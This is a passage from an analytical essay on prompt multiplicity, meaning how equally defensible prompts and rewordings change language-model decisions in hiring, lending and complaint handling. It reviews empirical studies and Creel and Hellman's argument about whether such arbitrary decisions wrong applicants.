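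To compare two screening systems, an auditor needs the same number and the same kinds of prompts for both. If one audit used 50 prompts and another used ten, the auditor can draw many random sets of ten from the 50 and average the ambiguity across those sets.

Testing more applicants does not make up for having few prompts, because every applicant faces the same few. Suppose two of ten prompts select Joan. Even if the insurer drew those ten at random from all its defensible prompts, the true share that would select her could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Kulynych and colleagues calculated that 5,000 random draws are enough to estimate the probability that two models disagree about one person to within about four percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number needed grows slowly as more people are added, so measuring a whole population is not much harder. Few organisations could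 write 5,000 defensible prompts, so most will have only rough figures for any one applicant.

### Separating the prompt from chance

The formulas so far assume that a prompt always gives the same person the same outcome, but a model's answers can vary from run to run.

Suppose two prompts each select Joan on 30% of runs, so the choice between them doesn't affect her chances. If an auditor runs each prompt once, the outcomes will still differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and the auditor may wrongly attribute the difference to the choice of prompt.

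After several runs of each prompt, the auditor can compare how often two runs of the same prompt disagree with how often runs of different prompts disagree. If the prompts select her with probabilities q₁ and q₂, runs of different prompts disagree with probability

q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)

and two runs of the same prompt disagree, on average across the two prompts, with probability

q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)

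Subtracting the disagreement rate for runs of the same prompt from the rate for runs of different prompts leaves (q₁ − q₂)². This is zero if the prompts select Joan equally often, even if each prompt's results vary from run to run. If one prompt selects her on 10% of runs and the other on 90%, runs of different prompts disagree 82% of the time and runs of the same prompt 18%. The difference of 64 percentage points is due to the prompt.

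Ambiguity needs a slightly different check, because it rises with the number of outcomes per applicant. An auditor who has tested ten prompts once each should compare the result with ten runs of a single prompt. If 20% of applicants get mixed outcomes from the ten prompts and 15% get mixed outcomes from the ten runs, chance could account for most of the ambiguity. Comparing ten prompts with only two runs would exaggerate the effect of the prompts.

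*Same Facts, Different Remedy* tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each of three remedies. The study compared pairs of answers by how much probability would have to move between remedies to turn one answer into the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.021 when Jev scored the same text twice, which reflects chance variation. It was almost three times as large, at 0.058, when the remedies were listed in reverse order. Rewording the complaint, which changes the case and not the prompt, moved the answer by 0.091.

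The organisation needs to know whether chance or the prompt causes more of the variation, because averaging many runs of one prompt would remove only the variation due to chance.

### Sixteen models and eight sets of questions

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and colleagues used ambiguity and self-consistency to study factual errors by language models. They had introduced the term "prompt multiplicity" in a 2025 workshop paper, *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation*. In the full study, they tested 16 open models from six families on eight sets of questions, including medical exam questions (Med-HALT), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and claims to judge true or false. The newest model was Llama 3 8B.

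The researchers varied the prompts differently depending on the set of questions. For five sets, they made 50 versions by changing or reordering the worked examples before the question. For Med-HALT and one other set, they shuffled the answer options 20 times. The last set, Wiki-FACTOR, had neither examples nor listed options, so they used software to paraphrase the text ten times. Instead of letting the model write a reply, they took the option it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, so random word selection cannot explain the changes in its answers.

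Shuffling the answer options on Med-HALT barely affected accuracy. For 14 of the 16 models, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 20 versions was below one percentage point. But ambiguity ranged from 31% to 70%, and ten models gave different answers across versions on more than half of the questions.

| Model on Med-HALT | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
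| Bloom 3B | 28.0% | 1.4 points | 70.1% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.1% | 0.6 points | 48.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31.0% |

Llama 2 13B Chat changed its answer on almost twice as many questions as Llama 3 8B Instruct, although the two have almost the same accuracy and both look very stable by accuracy alone. Somebody choosing between them would need the ambiguity figures to see this difference.

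Ganesh and colleagues then used self-consistency to divide the answers into three groups: steady and right, steady and wrong, and dependent on the prompt. They treated an answer as steady if its self-consistency was at least 0.8, which allows up to two of the 20 versions to differ from the rest. Models got about 25% to 30% of questions right on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, but only about 15% to 20% of answers were both right and steady. Most errors on TruthfulQA were steady, as one would expect when the errors are popular myths. On Med-HALT, the answers seemed to be guesses much more often.

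The study also tested four methods of detecting false answers without outside information, such as measuring the probability the model assigned to its own answer. These methods were much better at telling steady answers from unsteady ones than right answers from wrong ones. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that a screen's confident rejections are correct.

Letting the models look up Wikipedia articles made them more accurate overall, but it also made some consistently wrong answers vary with the wording of the prompt, because different wordings retrieved different articles. An insurer could have the same problem if its system searches a complaints handbook before each decision.

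Some of the ambiguity that Ganesh and colleagues measured is not prompt multiplicity in the sense that matters for decisions about people. They did not exclude prompts that performed worse than others. On one set of true-or-false claims, Llama 3 8B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points across prompts, so some prompts were clearly worse than others. The Wiki-FACTOR paraphrases changed the question itself, which is more like rewriting an applicant's CV than rewriting the employer's instructions, and nobody checked that the meaning stayed the same. The ambiguity figures also can't be compared across sets of questions, because the number of versions (10, 20 or 50) and the kind of change varied.

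The Med-HALT result avoids most of these problems, because only the order of the options changed and accuracy barely changed. But the models got 60% to 72% of those questions wrong. Two sets of answers can differ on at most about twice the error rate, which here is more than 100%, so the models' accuracy placed no limit on how much their answers could differ. The test also used factual questions rather than decisions about people, and the models were mostly older ones.

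## How often outcomes change in hiring, credit and complaints

Researchers have tested language models on job applications, loans and complaints. The results are easy to misread because some researchers changed the organisation's prompt and others rewrote the applicant's text. If a model grants a refund for one wording of a complaint but not another, the model is unstable, but we can't tell from that what would happen if the bank reworded its prompt.

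### Changing the organisation's prompt

Roy and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in their comparison of six answer forms. They measured how well each model's scores agreed with its yes-or-no answers, using the score cut-off that gave the closest match. Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the agreement rates for résumés the model shortlisted and those it rejected. They also removed three required qualifications from the résumé for each of 14 jobs to see which answer forms would reflect the loss.

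| Model | Agreement between scores and yes-or-no answers | Jobs (of 14) where the model shortlisted the weaker résumé less often | Jobs (of 14) where the average score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 91.8% | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 98.7% | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.9% | 11 | 14 |

Measured by balanced accuracy, scores and yes-or-no answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B disagreed about a fifth of the time, even at the best cut-off. New résumés would probably produce more disagreement, because Roy and colleagues chose each cut-off using the same résumés they tested it on. A fifth is not the share of applicants affected, because balanced accuracy gives shortlisted and rejected résumés equal weight whatever their numbers, and some of the disagreement is run-to-run variation.

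The two forms of answer are also not equally good. Losing three required qualifications hardly changed Nemotron-3-Ultra's yes-or-no answers, but it lowered the model's scores for every job. An employer that ran this test would have a reason to ask for scores, and the yes-or-no prompt would drop out of its defensible set. A checklist would not necessarily be better. When the models had to mark each qualification as present or absent, they correctly marked between 26% and 87% of the missing ones as absent. The results show how much can depend on the form of answer, but not how many people would get different outcomes from equally good forms.

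The order of candidates is a clearer case of arbitrariness, because no hiring policy favours one order over another. Given two résumés in one prompt, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, Nemotron-3-Ultra by 58% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 45%. These two models picked the stronger résumé less than half of the time when it came first. With four résumés in one prompt, the strongest was most likely to be picked in last place, and less likely the closer it was to the top. An employer that lists candidates alphabetically would therefore favour people with names late in the alphabet.

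Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller effect in the opposite direction. They tested five fairly recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and allowed ties in the rankings. When the models ranked four applications of varying quality, the first one listed gained an average of 0.11 places. An employer can't correct for order by assuming that the first or last candidate always has the advantage, because the favored position depends on the model and the prompt.

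Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded their instructions for rating job applicants from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.18 with the original wording, and 3.21 and 3.26 with the two alternatives. As with accuracy on the medical questions, the average can stay steady while individual ratings change. They studied differences between racial groups and between men and women, and do not report how often one applicant's rating changed.

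Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, collected almost exactly the data needed to measure prompt multiplicity, but for a different purpose. They gave four models fictional job applicants, borrowers and patients, with five versions of the instructions:

- decide directly;
- decide directly, with some extra procedural text;
- reason step by step before deciding;
- imagine an advocate and a sceptical reviewer debating the case;
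- decide, with the option of stating what further information would help.

An organisation could defend most of these. Morla and colleagues then varied the name on each profile and reported how often the decision changed between names under the same instructions. They did not report how often it changed between instructions under the same name, but anyone can calculate this from the 7,909 decisions they released.

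Their results do show how large run-to-run variation can be. When only the name on a job application changed, Claude Haiku 4.5's six scores for it typically spanned 10 to 15 points out of 100. Six identical requests would have produced about the same spread, which implies that the scores from two identical requests would typically differ by five to seven points. The three-point rise that got Joan an interview could easily be chance in a system like this. Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove this variation. Morla and colleagues sent one model three identical requests at temperature zero and got two different decisions.

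Changing the prompt hardly affected clear cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 advanced 99.3% of the job applicants designed to be strong and 0.2% of those designed to be weak, so nearly all the changed decisions must have involved borderline applicants, of whom it advanced 50.7%. In lending, it approved 93.8% of borderline applications, which leaves less room for a change in the prompt to alter the decision.

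Morla and colleagues also show that it is misleading to compare the spread of scores across many versions with the difference between only two runs. In an early draft of their paper, they compared the spread across six names with the difference between two runs and treated the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias. But even if names have no effect, the spread of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two. For five prompts, the ratio expected by chance would be about 2.1.

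In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on résumés with and without a request for a short explanation, but they too compared groups. There is still very little evidence on how often equally defensible prompts change individual outcomes. No published study seems to have given a leading current model realistic applications and a set of such prompts, then counted the people whose outcomes changed by more than run-to-run variation can explain.

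### Changing the complainant's words

The evidence is much better on the applicant's side. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Colin Priest kept the bank's prompt fixed and varied the complaint. Priest took real complaints about financial companies from a public US database and told two language models to rewrite each one in 36 styles without changing any facts. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of neighbourhood, two levels of education and three social classes. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then tested the main hypotheses once on 1,000 new ones.

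| System | Versions that got money | Pairs of versions with different decisions about money | Complaints with mixed decisions across 36 versions | Successful versions that would fail in another style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% | 28% |
| Jev | 8.6–11.4% | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% | 11–19% |

Jev's results are given as ranges because it judged both sets of rewrites. Its cut-off made it award money as often as the GPT model it was compared with.

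The last column is calculated from the others and matters most to somebody with a good claim. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time. In half of those cases (1.9% of the total), the first version got money and the second did not. Since 8.6% of versions got money, about 22% of the successful ones (1.9/8.6) would have got no money in another style. The 3.8% disagreement rate seems low mainly because most complaints get no money in any style.

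These decisions were still far from random. If GPT-4o-mini had awarded the same number of payments by lottery, two versions of a complaint would have received different decisions 15.7% of the time. Priest also changed the facts of 200 complaints. One edit added a documented bank error that cost the customer money, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini's payment rate differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two edits.

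Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-class styles got slightly more generous remedies on average, but the differences were small. Among the 1,000 new complaints, the largest gap in the rate of monetary awards was 0.47 percentage points, between college-educated and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini. A regulator who looked only at group averages would see almost nothing wrong, because changes that help some complainants cancel out changes that hurt others.

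Factual changes introduced by the rewriting models seem to explain only a small part of the instability, although the estimate for Jev is imprecise. Such changes could justify a different remedy, so Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare rewrites of 40 complaints with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 3.3% of the rewrites contained a change that could reasonably affect the remedy, and GPT-5.2 judged that 11.7% did. Both caught nearly all of the factual changes that Priest had deliberately included as a check, but they seldom agreed about which ordinary rewrites had a problem, so the true rate is uncertain. Leaving out every rewrite that either model flagged, along with any that changed a dollar amount, lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate for these complaints from 5.0% to 4.7% and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%.

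Run-to-run variation may explain more of the apparent effect of style. When GPT-4o-mini judged identical texts again some days later, 2.8% of its decisions changed. We can't subtract this from the 3.8%, because it covers changes between any of the three remedies, while the 3.8% covers only decisions about money. But it is large enough that some of the apparent effect must be chance.

For Jev, Priest estimated the sources of variation in the probability of a monetary award between versions of a complaint. The supposed writer's style accounted for only 1.6% of the variation. The choice between the two rewriting models accounted for 47%, the particular rewrite for 39%, and the order of the remedies in the prompt, together with run-to-run variation, for 12%. So a complainant's choice of AI writing assistant could matter more than whether the complaint sounds young or old, rich or poor. Of these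 sources, the bank's prompt controls only the order of the remedies, which accounted for at most 12% of the variation.

All of these results depend on one prompt, which told the models that banks typically award money for 3% of complaints and take no action on 66%. These figures show what companies reported doing, not whether those responses were right. A bank could defend including them as a guide, or omitting them so that the model judges each complaint on its merits. Priest didn't test a prompt without them, and removing them might change more decisions than any of the 36 styles.

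### A minority of complaints account for the changes

Across the 36 styles, GPT-4o-mini gave mixed decisions about money on 14.6% of complaints, and GPT-5-mini did so on 22.9%. If every complaint had been equally unstable, those shares would have been about 50% and about 70%, so the disagreement was concentrated in a minority of complaints.

Among complaints with mixed outcomes, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions from GPT-4o-mini about 26% of the time (3.8/14.6). That is about the rate expected if five or six of a complaint's 36 versions got one decision and the rest got the other. On average, the split was uneven, but the complainant still ran a real risk of choosing a wording that led to the less favorable decision.

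This pattern means the problem is less widespread but more serious than the average suggests. A bank can truthfully tell most complainants that their wording made no difference, but it can't say this to about one in seven, and it can't identify those people if it judges each complaint only once.

### Standardising and averaging

If style affects the outcome, a bank could rewrite every complaint in one plain, neutral and polite style before the model decides. Priest tried this with 500 complaints. Rewriting reduced GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social class by about 90%, and the model still responded almost as strongly to changes in the facts. But rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps, so that complaints originally written in younger and less educated styles did slightly better.

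Rewriting complaints in a standard style did not make individual decisions clearly more stable. On a scale where 0 means every version of a complaint got the same remedy, GPT-4o-mini's instability fell from 0.147 to 0.138, a difference that chance could explain, and Jev's did not improve. Priest plausibly attributes this to the standardising step, which is itself another rewrite and still leaves two versions of a complaint in slightly different words.

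Averaging helped a little more. Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles, had the model judge all three, and averaged the results, which reduced instability by nearly a fifth on the same scale. But when the bank had to make a single decision by majority vote, the rate at which two versions disagreed about money fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. Averaging Jev's answers over all six orders of the remedies reduced disagreement only from 3.3% to 3.2%. Even a small change in the average can move a complaint near the cut-off from one side to the other.

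### Rewritten résumés

The highest rates of change come from tests on résumés. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* reports a test with 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. The researchers produced each résumé in five versions: the original bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled layout that results when software extracts text from a document. An automatic check rejected versions that lost a required fact or gained an unsupported skill. A model scored each résumé separately, and the researchers checked which of two candidates for the same job scored higher.

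When the presentation changed, Llama 3.1 8B reversed 29.6% of these comparisons and Mistral 7B reversed 41.4%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

These rates are not comparable with the 3.8% for complaints. All six models were small (2 to 8 billion parameters), and none came close to the strongest models available in 2026. The researchers also counted any change in who was ahead as a reversal, including a change from a tie to a one-point lead. About a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, where no order is correct and a small change in score is likely to change the winner. A change in order matters to the candidates only if it changes whether one of them gets an interview.

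In one of the five versions, the employer's software jumbles the layout of a PDF, a change the applicant didn't make and probably never sees. For Qwen2.5 7B, the only model with separate figures for each version, the jumbled layout caused the most reversals (47.2%) and the wordier text the fewest (25.2%). The exact rates mean little because this model was not very good at telling strong candidates from weak ones. Still, an employer that checks the wording of its prompt should also check the text its software passes to the model.

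### Is prompt sensitivity a measurement artefact?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. Many tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the option labels, or search its reply for an exact phrase, and either method can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 versions of the prompt for each set. On one set, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts when they compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether Gemma's written replies were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

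This seriously challenges some of the evidence for prompt multiplicity. Ganesh and colleagues chose answers to the medical questions by comparing probabilities, so part of the ambiguity they found may come from that method. They might have found less ambiguity if the models had written out their answers.

However, Hua and colleagues mostly measured average accuracy, and their data show that individual answers were less steady. Human judges marked the replies to 300 questions under all 12 prompts, and for 27% of the questions the reply was right under some prompts and wrong under others. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues find the agreement on the other 73% reassuring, which is fair when the aim is to compare models. But if each question were an applicant and each correct reply an interview offer, the choice of prompt would decide the outcome for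 more than a quarter of applicants. This isn't an estimate for real screening, because comparing 12 prompts gives a larger share than comparing two would, and the models were mostly small or older.

A scoring error can also cause harm outside a laboratory. If a bank's software misreads a model's reply of "I would be inclined to approve" as a refusal, the customer is refused. Organisations can largely avoid such errors by requiring a fixed form of answer. Priest did this, as did Roy and colleagues, so misreading free-form replies can't explain the instability those studies found.

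Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) answer the objection more directly in *JudgeSense*. They tested 25 models on four text-grading tasks, each with a small set of permitted answers and two instructions that differed only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They ran each instruction twice to subtract run-to-run variation. The table gives the remaining effect of the wording in percentage points.

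| Task | Average of models | Llama 3 8B | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a statement true? | 5.7 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 33.2 | 18.0 | 6.2 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 3.4 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Which reply is better? | 4.5 | 5.8 | too few results | 1.9 |

The averages leave out results from models that disagreed with themselves too often for the comparison to mean much.

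The results in the table partly support the view that weak models cause the instability. Llama 3 8B was much less stable than the two newer models, and Gemini 3.7 Flash changed only 1% to 2% of its answers on the three tasks with two options. But ratings were far less stable than choices between two options, even for Claude Opus 4.7. Two ratings had to match exactly to count as agreement, which makes agreement less likely, but coherence was still the least stable task after Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories. Newer models are also not always more stable. GPT-5-mini's decisions on complaints changed more often than GPT-4o-mini's, though GPT-5-mini judged its own set of rewrites and some of the difference may be run-to-run variation.

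For some models, chance matters much more than wording. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a summary the same coherence rating 74% of the time when the instruction was repeated word for word, and 72% of the time when the wording changed. A bank using such a model would gain little from searching for better wording until it had reduced the randomness.

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* after reviewers found problems, including an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers and so made a consistent model seem to contradict itself. The current version automatically checks for such reversals, but no person or independent model has confirmed that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing. Some of the remaining disagreement could therefore be a reasonable response to slight differences in meaning.

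*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test that reduced the role of chance by comparing majority verdicts from repeated runs. Two OpenAI models judged each of ten questions 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. The two prompts produced the same majority verdict on eight questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven for GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that repeating one prompt many times doesn't remove the effect of choosing that prompt.

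### What the figures support

Scoring methods and weak models explain many of the most dramatic results, but not all of the instability. A reasonable guess is that switching between two equally defensible prompts would change a strong current model's yes-or-no answer for a few percent of people, most of them borderline cases. Scores and rankings would probably change more often. This guess rests mainly on grading tasks and on complaints that were themselves reworded, so it could be far off for a particular lender or employer.

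An organisation could measure how often its outcomes change by submitting 500 past applications five times with each of ten prompts, which makes 25,000 requests. Morla and colleagues put the price of 1,080 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 at about $2.20, so the test would cost about $50 at that rate. Longer applications and a stronger model would cost more, but the expense hardly explains why so few organisations have published how often their outcomes change.

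## Does a single prompt-dependent decision wrong the applicant?

Suppose the insurer tests its prompts and finds that Joan is one of the few people whose outcome depends on which one it uses. She lost an interview because of the order in which a recruiter happened to list four criteria. She will probably call the decision arbitrary, but the insurer may not have wronged her. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision by a single private employer or lender generally wrongs nobody. In their view, the moral problem begins when many organisations shut out the same person.

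### What "arbitrary" can mean

Joan might mean that the decision was unpredictable. Creel and Hellman agree that people have an interest in being able to plan, but they doubt that applicants have a general right to a predictable employer. If an advertisement lists certain qualifications and somebody spends a weekend applying on that basis, the employer may owe her a decision based on those qualifications because it advertised them. Creel and Hellman are unsure about even that. They imagine an employer who interviews three strong candidates, realises that she had misunderstood the job, and hires someone with quite different qualities. She doesn't seem to have wronged the three candidates.

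"Arbitrary" can also mean that no rule constrained the decision. Creel and Hellman think this complaint rarely fits an algorithm, because an algorithm is a set of rules. An applicant might also want the rule to be one she can understand, or one that gives the same result when run again. They reply that an employer who openly hires whomever he likes, by a method he can't put into words, does not clearly wrong anyone. They also expect that algorithms can easily give the same result again.

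Creel and Hellman find "unreasonable" the most plausible meaning of "arbitrary", which raises the question of whose reasons count. A lender could refuse a loan because many loans like it would crash the housing market, because the borrower would default and ruin her credit, or because the lender would lose money. If lenders have a duty to protect society or the borrower, a lender that neglects this duty is at fault for the neglect, and calling its decision arbitrary adds no further objection. Creel and Hellman therefore turn to the lender's own aims, and conclude that a selection method is arbitrary if it serves the organisation's own aims worse than another available method.

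They add two qualifications. One mistake does not make a method arbitrary, since every method makes mistakes and the lender cares about its results over all cases. A lender that follows good evidence also does not act arbitrarily, even if that evidence later proves misleading.

### Why an isolated arbitrary decision may wrong no one

Creel and Hellman's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An applicant who calls a decision arbitrary is best understood as complaining that, on the evidence, the organisation's method serves its own aims poorly.
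2. That complaint shows that the organisation wronged her only if it owes applicants a duty to pursue its own aims well.
3. Organisations have no such general duty. They should consider other people's interests, but this doesn't oblige them to serve their own interests efficiently.
4. So an arbitrary decision does not wrong the applicant merely because it is arbitrary.

The duty in the second premise does sound odd, because the applicant would be telling the lender, "You owe it to me to 'do what seems reasonably likely to be good for you'."

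Creel and Hellman allow several exceptions, but in each one something other than arbitrariness explains the wrong. An employer that announces its criteria and then uses others may have broken a promise. An employer that rejects people because of their race wrongs them even if race predicts performance, so inefficiency can't be what makes the rejection wrong. Criminal courts have special duties to be accurate.

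The argument also applies only where nothing sets the criteria in advance, so it doesn't cover all complaints. If a bank has overcharged a customer, it owes her the money, and refusing to pay wrongs her whichever prompt produced the refusal. A goodwill payment is more like a job offer, because no criteria set in advance determine who should get one.

The second premise is the weakest, because the applicant can instead say that the organisation harmed her and that only a good reason could justify the harm. A man who drills at three in the morning to stop a flood in his home has an excuse. If he drills for no purpose, the neighbours can complain that he woke them for nothing, without claiming that he owed it to them to look after his own plumbing.

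Creel and Hellman accept similar reasoning about large-scale exclusion, which they think an organisation must justify. For an isolated case, they could reply that an employer who doesn't hire Joan takes nothing that belonged to her. This reply seems fair for one interview but weaker for a mortgage.

### Two equally good prompts

Even if Joan won that argument, it would help her only against a bad prompt. To show that the insurer acted arbitrarily in Creel and Hellman's sense, she has to name a method that would have served the insurer better. She can't name the prompt that puts customer experience first, because the evidence favours neither order. Her complaint gets weaker as the evidence that the two prompts are equally good gets stronger.

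One of Creel and Hellman's examples has the same structure. Ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One screening model accepts all of them except Juan, and another accepts all of them except Alice. Each model makes one mistake, so the employer has no self-interested reason to prefer either. If the employer happens to use the one that rejects Juan, on Creel and Hellman's account he has been unlucky but the employer has not wronged him.

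An organisation that hasn't tested its prompt can't use this defence. If a little testing would have found a better prompt, it is reasonable to call the organisation's choice of prompt arbitrary, even in the strict sense.

The insurer's reasons are also incomplete because it had a reason to list the criteria in some order, but no reason to prefer this one. In his Tanner Lectures, the social theorist Jon Elster calls this "picking", as opposed to "choosing". Picking can't be wrong in itself, because no organisation could operate without it. Joan therefore has to show that, by picking, the insurer denied her something she had a claim to. She might say that it should have treated her like similar applicants, that it owed her a reason, or that it should have done more because so much was at stake.

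### Would the same application get the same result?

Creel and Hellman, writing in 2022 before language models were common in hiring, say that an algorithm will give the same result for the same input. Language models often don't, and Morla and colleagues found that results varied even at temperature zero.

Creel and Hellman say that algorithms with built-in randomness are still reproducible "at a higher level of abstraction". If Joan has a 30% chance of passing both today and tomorrow, the procedure is stable even though her result may change. This is a good answer for a lottery that somebody designed, but nobody at the insurer chose the 30%, or would know about it without running her application many times. An equally good applicant might have a 70% chance, and the supplier could change both figures by updating the model.

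Editing the prompt creates a bigger problem. Suppose the recruiter looks at the first 200 results on Wednesday, decides that too few people with call-centre experience are getting through, and moves customer experience to the top of the prompt's list. An applicant with Joan's exact CV would get 64 if scored on Monday and 67 if scored on Thursday. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describes this form of arbitrariness, in which people get different decisions only because they went through the process at different times.

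Describing the procedure at a higher level of abstraction doesn't help here, because it now includes the recruiter's habit of editing, which no rule governs. Creel and Hellman similarly argue that when an employer sometimes ignores its algorithm, the real procedure includes the person who decides when to ignore it. The chapter also warns that programmers who turn a vague policy into software may end up setting the policy themselves. A recruiter who writes a prompt from a vague job description can easily do the same.

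A decision that depends on the choice of prompt can be arbitrary in a sense that Creel and Hellman thought unlikely to apply to algorithms. An insurer can avoid much of this arbitrariness by fixing the prompt and the model version before applications open. If it has told applicants that it will assess everyone the same way, changing the prompt partway through breaks a promise, which can wrong an applicant even on Creel and Hellman's view.

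### Should similar applicants get similar results?

Joan could object that the insurer interviewed people no better than her. Creel and Hellman consider two versions of the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. The first requires an organisation to apply its rule consistently, and a fixed prompt with steady answers does that. The second requires the rule itself to treat similar people alike, so they ask what makes people similar. Following the legal scholar Peter Westen, they say that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. In their example, a tall man and a short woman are equally good at making widgets, but the algorithm selects only her. The company has missed a good worker, and they conclude that this is the old complaint that a method serves the company's aims poorly.

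That works when the company could have hired both. Suppose instead that 150 equally good applicants want 100 posts, and the employer takes the first 100 in alphabetical order. No other method would have served the employer better. Yet the employer treated 50 people differently from 100 others who are just like them for its purposes. Their complaint can't be about efficiency, so Creel and Hellman seem wrong to think that the principle adds nothing.

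It's less clear what the 50 can ask for, since there aren't enough posts for all 150 people. The employer could treat everyone equally by rejecting them all, and *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes the philosopher John Broome as saying fairness is perfectly achieved if all candidates get the same quantity of a good, even if that is none. Hardly anyone would want an employer to do this, so fairness can't be all that matters. But the 50 could reasonably ask for an equal chance. A lottery would have given each of the 150 a two-in-three chance, whereas alphabetical order made 100 people certain to succeed and 50 certain to fail.

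This gives Joan a real complaint, though probably a small one. A patient who needs a kidney has a strong claim to it, while a job applicant seems to have a claim only to fair consideration, not to the job. An employer that denies tied applicants an equal chance therefore does a much less serious wrong than a hospital that denies tied patients one.

Joan also may not have been tied with anyone. If her rival for the last interview is Hannah Cole, a mathematics graduate who has never worked with customers, the insurer can't rank the two, but that doesn't make them equally good.

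### Does the insurer owe Joan a reason?

Joan might accept that somebody had to be turned down and still want to know why it was her. The insurer can truthfully say that it needed some way to choose, that its prompt was as good as any other it knew of, and that it applied the prompt to everyone, but not that Joan was less suited to the job than the people it interviewed.

Creel and Hellman doubt that the value of explanations lies in showing that a decision wasn't arbitrary. They offer three other purposes. Having to explain a decision makes it harder to reject people for forbidden reasons such as race. An explanation also tells applicants what to improve and lets them correct mistakes, as when a lender refuses a loan because of a bankruptcy that never happened. None of these purposes requires every rejection to rest on a difference in merit.

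This seems right, because demanding such a difference would rule out almost any cut-off. An applicant who scores 64 when the pass mark is 65 is in much the same position as Joan, even if every examiner agrees about the 64. An organisation can usually give people just below a cut-off only a reason for having it.

But the purposes on Creel and Hellman's list also limit what the insurer may tell Joan. Suppose it writes that her numeracy was too weak, and she spends six months on a statistics course, although moving one line of the prompt would have got her an interview. Ganesh and colleagues make the general point that whether and how people can improve their outcome may depend on arbitrary choices in a model's design. The letter would harm Joan by giving her a false picture of why she failed, and that wrongs her more clearly than the rejection did. An insurer that doesn't know whether her result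 depended on the prompt should be careful about telling her what to improve.

### High stakes and public power

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues for a stricter standard, because people would not tolerate a lender that decided by tossing a coin or an employer that chose applicants by the colour of their trainers. According to the chapter, such methods fail to respect the seriousness of the decision and the people it affects, and being able to apply elsewhere may do little to change that.

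The trainers are a poor comparison for Joan's case, because their colour has no bearing on who will do the job well, whereas both of the insurer's prompts list sensible criteria. High stakes more plausibly require an organisation to test its prompts more thoroughly before treating them as equal. A mortgage lender should do much more testing than a shop that sends out discount vouchers. If several prompts remain after that, respect for the applicant can't require the lender to use the best one, because it doesn't know which, if any, is best.

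High stakes can also be a reason to give people the benefit of the doubt. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies a system that has assessed inmates' risk of reoffending for more than 15 years. The researchers built many similarly accurate models and found that a simple policy of giving each inmate the lowest risk assigned by any model handled disagreements well. They also found that the models agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case, which left fewer disagreements to resolve.

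A prison can give inmates the benefit of the doubt because the number of low-risk ratings isn't fixed, although underrating a dangerous inmate can cause harm. An employer with 100 posts can't do the same, because each applicant favored this way displaces another. Scarcity therefore matters as well as the stakes. A lender that could afford one more borderline loan has less excuse than the insurer for letting its choice of prompt settle the decision.

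Prompt-dependent decisions are even harder to justify when public bodies make them. The chapter points out that governments have a monopoly over many important decisions, so a person who is refused cannot try another decision-maker. Public bodies also often decide whether someone meets the criteria for an entitlement. If two prompts produce different answers about whether a claimant qualifies for a disability benefit, one answer is wrong about what the state owes her, and a wrongful refusal is an injustice however carefully the agency chose its prompt.

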